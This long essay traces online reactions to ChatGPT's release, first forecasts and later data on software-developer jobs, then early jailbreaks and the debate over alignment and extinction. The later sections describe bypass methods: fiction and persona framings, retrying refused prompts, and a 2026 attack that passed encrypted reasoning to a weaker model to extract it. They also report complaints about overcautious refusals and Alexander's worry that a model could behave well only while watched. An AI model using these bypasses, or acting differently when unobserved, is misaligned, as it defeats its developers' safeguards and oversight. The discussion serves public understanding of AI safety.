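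Other commenters argued from history that demand for programmers had grown even though frameworks, ready-made libraries and plug-ins had all made them faster. In the co-founder thread, someone made the same point about low-code tools, which let people assemble programs from visual blocks. They said companies had as many application developers as before, and that most people using the tools were developers.

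The user jstx1 pointed out that this argument depends on how much demand for software grows. If AI made every engineer ten times as productive, the number of jobs would stay the same if customers wanted ten times as much software, but would halve if they wanted only five times as much. Another commenter replied with the Jevons paradox, named after a nineteenth-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines increased the use of coal. Cheaper software might create enough new demand to employ everyone, and some of the extra effort could go into improving bad software. A third commenter thought that people had not yet automated even a tenth of what they could.

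Opinions on pay were similarly divided. One commenter expected a freelance programmer using ChatGPT to charge less for a whole app but more per hour, benefiting both programmer and client. Another, Jack000, expected the industry to become like music, with a few people earning a great deal and the rest almost nothing. Jack000 also predicted that 90 percent of the people building simple database applications would lose their jobs once developers connected such models to a compiler and trained them on the results.

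### Employment since 2022

Programming is a good test of these forecasts. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2026) points out that AI's abilities are furthest along there. Models now run their own code and use the errors to correct it, so something close to Jack000's condition has been met, but the mass job losses have not followed. The economist James Bessen counted a record 2.5 million software developers in the United States in February 2026, over 400,000 more than when ChatGPT appeared (*Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, 2026).

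Bessen gives the same explanation as the optimists. Between 2022 and 2025 the amount of software produced per developer grew by 6.0 percent a year, up from 3.9 percent in the two decades before. But total output grew faster, at about 9.3 percent a year, so companies needed more developers even though each unit of software took less work. Bessen thinks this may not last. In textiles, cheaper cloth increased employment for over a century, until people had all the cloth they wanted and further price cuts no longer raised sales much.

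Jobs can also be lost while the total grows, if it would otherwise have grown more. The Federal Reserve economists Crane and Soto (2026) tried to measure this in *AI and Coder Employment*. They compared the actual number of coders with the number there would have been if coders had kept a constant share of the jobs in each industry. Coder employment was still rising, but after adjusting for changes in the size of each industry, its growth was about three percentage points a year slower than before ChatGPT.

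That figure leaves out part of the Jevons effect, so it does not measure AI's net effect on coders. If cheaper code makes the software industry expand, the method attributes that growth to the industry rather than to AI. Still, the result is evidence against the commenters who thought that better tools would leave demand for programmers untouched.

The forecasts about juniors have held up best. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP that cover 3.5 to 5 million workers a month. It ranks occupations by how much of the work a language model could affect. Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the most exposed two-fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 percent in the rest. Employment of young workers in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19 percent lower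 than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). There was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

These occupations include accounting and customer service as well as programming. According to the study's 2025 version, as quoted in Sivan's *Canaries in the AI-First Workplace*, employment of developers aged 22 to 25 fell by 20 percent between October 2022 and July 2025. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the payroll figures monthly, still showed a large decline for this group in July 2026, with modest declines for the next-youngest developers and growth for the older ones.

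The decline looked more like what lordswork asked about than the shrinking team rvz described. Companies hired fewer young people into jobs exposed to AI, but they did not dismiss them at a higher rate than before, and fewer of them left their employers. The decline was concentrated in occupations where people hand whole tasks to AI, and did not appear where they mostly use it to learn or to improve their own work.

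Pay has not fallen as the pessimists predicted. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between occupations more and less exposed to AI. For a time after ChatGPT's release, young developers' pay rose somewhat faster than older developers' pay, perhaps because companies had cut back on hiring lower-paid juniors, which raises the average even if no individual's pay changes. But base pay excludes bonuses and company shares, which can be a large part of a developer's income. Employers are also slow to cut salaries, so pay could still fall later.

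### AI, interest rates and over-hiring

ChatGPT's effect on jobs is hard to measure because it launched after the Federal Reserve had begun raising interest rates in March 2022, and while technology companies were cutting back after over-hiring during the pandemic. *What is really happening to jobs?*, a 2026 review from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research, cites two studies in which hiring in occupations exposed to AI began to fall after the rate rises but before ChatGPT's release. The review also casts doubt on many companies' claims that AI caused their layoffs, since some may be correcting earlier over-hiring or freeing up money to invest in AI.

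Interest rates do not seem to explain the gap in employment growth between young workers in different occupations. The jobs most exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates than others; construction, for example, is very sensitive to rates and barely exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment grew 17.9 percentage points less in the most exposed fifth of occupations than in the least exposed fifth, and 17.8 points less after adjusting for interest rates. Their measure of sensitivity comes from rate changes before 2020, which mainly affected industries that produce goods, so it may understate the harm to office work. The gap also kept widening long after rates had peaked, which is stronger evidence against interest rates as the explanation.

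Over-hiring is harder to rule out for programmers than for other workers. The economists repeated their analysis without computer occupations, and then without technology companies, and the gap hardly shrank. So a slump in the technology industry cannot explain what happened to young accountants or receptionists. But because the test excludes developers, it cannot show what happened to them. It also cannot rule out the effect on developers of a 2022 change in American tax law that stopped companies from deducting the full cost of software development at once. In their February note, *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen themselves attributed the steep fall among young developers to several causes.

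In that note, the economists also found that the decline among exposed young workers became notable only in 2024, once they allowed for changes in each company's overall employment. At least part of the earlier fall therefore had other causes, as one would expect if the ChatGPT of 2022 needed as much checking as hansonkd and qualudeheart found. In the August revision, these company-level estimates turned out to be sensitive to how the economists processed the data.

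Adjusting for education makes the largest difference, cutting the gap from about 18 points to 9. Graduates may have suffered from something unrelated to AI, such as disrupted schooling in the pandemic, in which case the smaller figure is closer to AI's effect. Or AI may be best at the written knowledge that universities teach, in which case the adjustment removes part of the effect it is meant to isolate.

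The payroll sample may also exaggerate the problem for the country as a whole. From 2022 to 2024 it showed a gap of about 13 points, while a large government survey showed a gap of only 2. The difference came mainly from education, health and public administration. In professional, information and financial services the gaps were similar, at 23 and 21 points, so the survey gives little reason to think the problem is smaller for young programmers.

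The evidence so far supports a narrower version of the fears in the threads. AI has probably reduced the hiring of young developers since about 2024, adding to a slump that had already begun, but the profession as a whole has kept growing. It is too early to say whether lordswork was right about the supply of senior developers, because someone who failed to find a first programming job in 2024 would not be senior yet anyway. Any shortage would appear only in the years ahead, when companies may need fewer senior developers or may find that they have trained too few.

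## Early jailbreaks and the talk of alignment and existential risk

Some users tried to get answers that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse. People soon called a request worded for this purpose a jailbreak. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT on Release Day*, a post on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in the dangers of AI, reported that users had found several methods by the end of the first day and that OpenAI seemed to be adding safeguards already. Most methods presented the request as fiction or gave ChatGPT a role to play. A year later, Gizmodo called getting past the early limits "trivial".

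On December 2, a tweet by Dare Obasanjo about tricking ChatGPT topped Hacker News. He compared the sight to an Asimov novel coming to life. Isaac Asimov's robots have built-in laws, and many of his plots depend on those laws conflicting or people getting around them. No copy of the comments turned up, so this section omits the forum's first reaction to jailbreaks.

The comparison with Asimov's robots has a flaw. A commenter in a later thread on Asimov pointed out that his robots are logical machines, while language models learn from human writing and are better at creative work than at rigorous reasoning. ChatGPT also had no laws to get around, since its training had only made refusals likely.

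### A game and a grievance

In *A new AI game* (2022), Willison treated jailbreaking as entertainment. The player asked ChatGPT for ideas for crimes, which it refused to give, and then had to persuade it to answer. The refusal made the game harder because it stayed in the conversation, but once ChatGPT began to play along, those replies stayed there too and helped the player. Willison eventually got it to suggest cannibalism. As he typed the post, Copilot completed his list of crimes without being asked: steal a car, drive it into a building, steal the building and sell it.

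Willison suspected that nobody could fix the problem. Training can make a model that predicts the next word very unlikely to list crimes, but the model has no place to store an absolute ban on doing so. He wrote that if a safe chatbot was impossible, the public needed to know.

The fullest surviving Hacker News discussion of ChatGPT's refusals is in a late-December thread about its political leanings. Many commenters were annoyed by the refusals. One reported that ChatGPT would not rank fruits by deliciousness, and rejected the idea of such a ranking, until the user asked for a Python data structure of "Universal Deliciousness Scores". Another could not get a factual answer about what Nazis or slave-owners had believed.

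Several commenters discussed ChatGPT's refusal to argue for fossil fuels over renewable energy. Some got the argument by assigning it to a fictional character, but others got it by asking plainly, and at least two found that resending a refused request unchanged often worked. One of them concluded that a couple of refusals were poor evidence of political bias. For the same reason, someone whose jailbreak worked after a refusal could not tell whether the new wording made the difference without also retrying the original request.

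Some jailbreaks only seemed to work. A commenter who had tried many of them found that most had stopped working. With one popular prompt, ChatGPT played a persona supposedly free of all limits, agreed to browse the web, and then made up news stories. The persona also said it wanted free will. As with Degrave's imaginary computer, ChatGPT was writing what suited the role, so this was no more evidence that it wanted free will than the made-up stories were evidence that it could browse the web.

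The more serious complaint was about whose interests the model served. One commenter thought OpenAI was right to block climate change denial, but concluded that people should not trust any model they had not trained themselves, because it might work against them. Another wanted the law to treat chatbots like kitchen knives, holding users responsible if they hurt themselves, but to set strict rules for institutions. A third feared that the public would get a restricted model while the rich kept one that could speculate freely.

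A commenter defending the filters replied that an unfiltered ChatGPT would argue that the Holocaust was justified, and that OpenAI did not want to run such a service. In a later thread about jailbreaks, a commenter called censoring a language model silly because its output was only text. One person cited gun deaths to argue that safety can depend on what people know, and another asked how many traffic deaths the world would have avoided by keeping the wheel secret.

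### Alexander's warning

In a December 2022 essay, the blogger Scott Alexander argued that jailbreaks should be taken seriously. Its title suggested that it might be bad for the leading AI companies to have so little control over their own models. Alexander argued that OpenAI had cared about preventing offensive chatbots, had worked hard at it and had failed, which mattered even if readers did not care about offensive chatbots themselves. People used to say that an AI would only do what its programmers told it to, he noted, but nobody at OpenAI had programmed ChatGPT to explain how to hotwire a car.

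Others had argued that any AI clever enough to be dangerous would also be clever enough to know what its makers wanted. Alexander replied that ChatGPT could already explain its rules and the reasons for them, then break those rules. So a model's ability to explain a rule is weak evidence that it will follow it.

He also doubted that more RLHF would be enough. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had tried to train a story-writing model to avoid violence, and Alexander said it took about 6,000 examples of failures to halve the failure rate. If every further 6,000 halved it again, 60,000 examples would cut the rate about a thousandfold (2¹⁰ = 1,024), but with a million people using the chatbot, some would still find the remaining failures.

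Training could also replace one fault with another. Alexander supposed that OpenAI's raters rewarded answers for being helpful, true and inoffensive, and these aims can conflict. In one example, ChatGPT would not say that men are taller than women on average, apparently because the question resembled an offensive one. He worried most that a later model that understood its training could behave well while people were watching and badly afterwards. RLHF as OpenAI practised it had no defence against that.

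Jailbreaks are weak evidence for the fear that an AI system will secretly pursue its own aims. Alignment is the problem of making a system pursue what its makers or users intend, and in a jailbreak the makers and the user intend different things. A LessWrong commenter compared ChatGPT to a genie that follows every order, with new orders overriding old ones. Such a model is too obedient, which is a different fault from having secret aims.

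The objection does not refute Alexander's narrower claim. A commenter on *ChatGPT's Misalignment Isn't What You Think* distinguished between what is good for humanity, what OpenAI tried to do and what it managed to do. They blamed ordinary organisational stupidity for the gap between what is good for humanity and what OpenAI tried to do, but counted the gap between OpenAI's aims and its results as a failure of alignment.

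No copy of a Hacker News thread on the essay turned up, but readers argued with Alexander in the comments on his blog. One proposed removing the unwanted material from the training data and retraining the model, so that no trick could bring it back. This could work for some narrow subjects. But a participant in the LessWrong discussion noted that chemistry students, police officers and crime novelists need much of the same information as criminals, so removing it would make the model less useful to them.

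Another reader of the blog objected to the assumption that more computing power would produce real intelligence, and compared it to expecting the computers of 1950s science fiction to grow larynxes. A former employee of a defence contractor said that colleagues there used to list ways for terrorists to cause mass deaths, and had concluded that the only reason these had not happened was that terrorists were not very bright. The former employee thought a helpful AI could make up for that, even if it had no plans of its own. This argument ties jailbreaks most directly to catastrophe, since it requires only a capable model and a user who can get past its refusals.

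### Was OpenAI surprised?

The introduction to the LessWrong post quoted Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could kill everyone. He thought OpenAI had probably believed in its precautions but had nobody who was really creative about breaking things, so people online got around them within a day.

A commenter replied that this showed a poor understanding of the situation. OpenAI had warned at launch that the model would "sometimes respond to harmful instructions", and the attacks were so easy to find that its staff must have known of some. The commenter argued that releasing the model anyway made sense. Most of the forbidden information could be found with a web search, and a user who had to coax an answer out of ChatGPT could hardly claim to have been misled by it. A visible failure might also attract researchers and give rivals a reason to do better.

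The same commenter thought AI carried a large risk of catastrophe, and worried that companies would ignore warnings about it if the people giving them misjudged what the companies knew. The launch post confirms the commenter's view that OpenAI expected jailbreaks, but it does not show that OpenAI foresaw how many there would be. The two still agreed on the more important point, that OpenAI had no working strategy for preventing jailbreaks.

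Another participant asked why the problem was taking so long to solve. One answer was that a model learns a general ability from enormous amounts of text, and many parts of the network may come to depend on it. Later training can more easily add a narrow patch ("don't use the ability here") than remove the ability, so a request for a poem on the same subject may not trigger the patch.

One participant noted that OpenAI had used about 20,000 comparisons between answers to train WebGPT, an earlier model that could browse the web, while GPT-3's initial training had used some 300 billion tokens. The participant expected jailbreaks to be easier to fix than false answers, at least for practical purposes, but hoped that people would not then assume that much smarter models would be as easy to align.

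Another commenter compared the safeguard to a well-educated nine-year-old guarding a door, told to chat politely with everyone who wants to come in. People could attack ChatGPT in ordinary language, without the programming skill needed to break into older software, and could try as often as they liked.

### How often extinction came up

The late-December thread gives a rough idea of how common such worries were on Hacker News. Of about a hundred comments, three raised the possibility of AI turning on humanity, all at least partly as a joke. Two mentioned Skynet, the computer network that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films. In the third, a naive engineer lets AIs replicate and remove their human biases, which leads to doomsday; the writer was "only partially joking". A fourth comment dismissed the idea, saying that ChatGPT was not HAL, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*,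 unless people gave it HAL's power. Nobody used the word "alignment" in its technical sense.

One of the Skynet commenters nevertheless made an argument close to Alexander's. The commenter did not think Skynet was a near-term problem, but guessed that many OpenAI engineers saw stopping a chatbot from defending genocide as practice for stopping a future AI from committing it. If people could build only language models for now, the commenter argued, they might as well start by trying to make one that would not write essays in favour of genocide. The stored copy does not show who replied to whom, so it is unclear how others responded to this argument.

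That thread was about politics, so extinction was unlikely to come up, and other threads may have been different. On December 5, in *AI Safety Pitches post ChatGPT* (2022), ojorgensen asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum for short ways to interest the public in AI safety. Within an hour, someone replied with a link to Hacker News item 33872062, saying it had got attention on the site. The reply doesn't give the item's title, and no copy of the item turned up, so it is unclear whether Hacker News readers were discussing extinction, jailbreaks or something else.

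Commenters were more specific about dangers that did not require a more intelligent AI. One wrote "No, forget violent killbots" in the co-founder thread, and expected people to use ChatGPT within the year to infiltrate social networks, including Hacker News, and gather followers and influence. The commenter also predicted that machine-written articles would eventually outnumber human ones, and that outrage would spread because people believed they were reacting to their friends' posts.

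The commenter mainly argued that testing a single chatbot for accuracy missed this danger. Others were treating the technology like one AI player at a poker table with nine people, the commenter said, and should instead imagine swarms of bots working for competing groups. In the commenter's view, the bots could do harm without being right, and people would even welcome them because they did better on many measures.

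In the December thread, another commenter thought the most urgent danger was websites full of generated text, designed to make readers angry and earn money from their clicks. A commenter under the LessWrong post on misalignment relayed a similar prediction from users of the message board 4chan. They expected that by 2035 propaganda and trolling by language models would have ruined the open internet, and people would talk to each other only in apps that checked their identity. The forecast about Hacker News soon came true on a small scale, as dang was already banning generated comments that month.

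### Jailbreaks and "doomers" since then

Alexander had predicted that OpenAI might eventually reach the usual standard of computer security, where only intelligence agencies and a few obsessives could break the safeguards. Gizmodo found the safeguards more effective after a year, but models have remained open to attack. In August 2026, Willison described how researchers had obtained the hidden reasoning that some models write before they answer. Developers encrypted this reasoning but used the same key for every model in a family, so the researchers could pass the encrypted text to the family's weakest model and jailbreak it into copying the reasoning out in plain words. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was the easiest to attack. The researchers told the developers, and the attack then stopped working. It took far more expertise than the tricks of 2022, and better refusals in the strongest model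 would not have prevented it.

Talk of extinction on Hacker News has become more detailed. In August 2025 the user godelski, who works on the architecture of AI models, put the probability of doom ("P(doom)") quite low, but said that with so much at stake it only had to be clearly above zero to deserve attention. The user complained that "doomers" made AI more dangerous. If the United States and China each believe the other could build a decisive weapon, godelski argued, neither can risk stopping, and people in a hurry do not study how their systems work. As a remedy, godelski proposed that the two countries develop AI together, in the open, and treat secret programmes as acts of aggression, but expected everyone to say they would cooperate if the others would.

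The user empiricus replied that the fear of doom was probably the only argument for cooperating and slowing down. The reply is strong because godelski's own plan asks rivals to give up a possible advantage, and they would need a reason to do so. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, a memo online in July 2026 from MIRI, the institute Yudkowsky co-founded, notes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic have since voiced support for a coordinated halt to the AI race. Their support is conditional on coordination, which is roughly the answer godelski had predicted.
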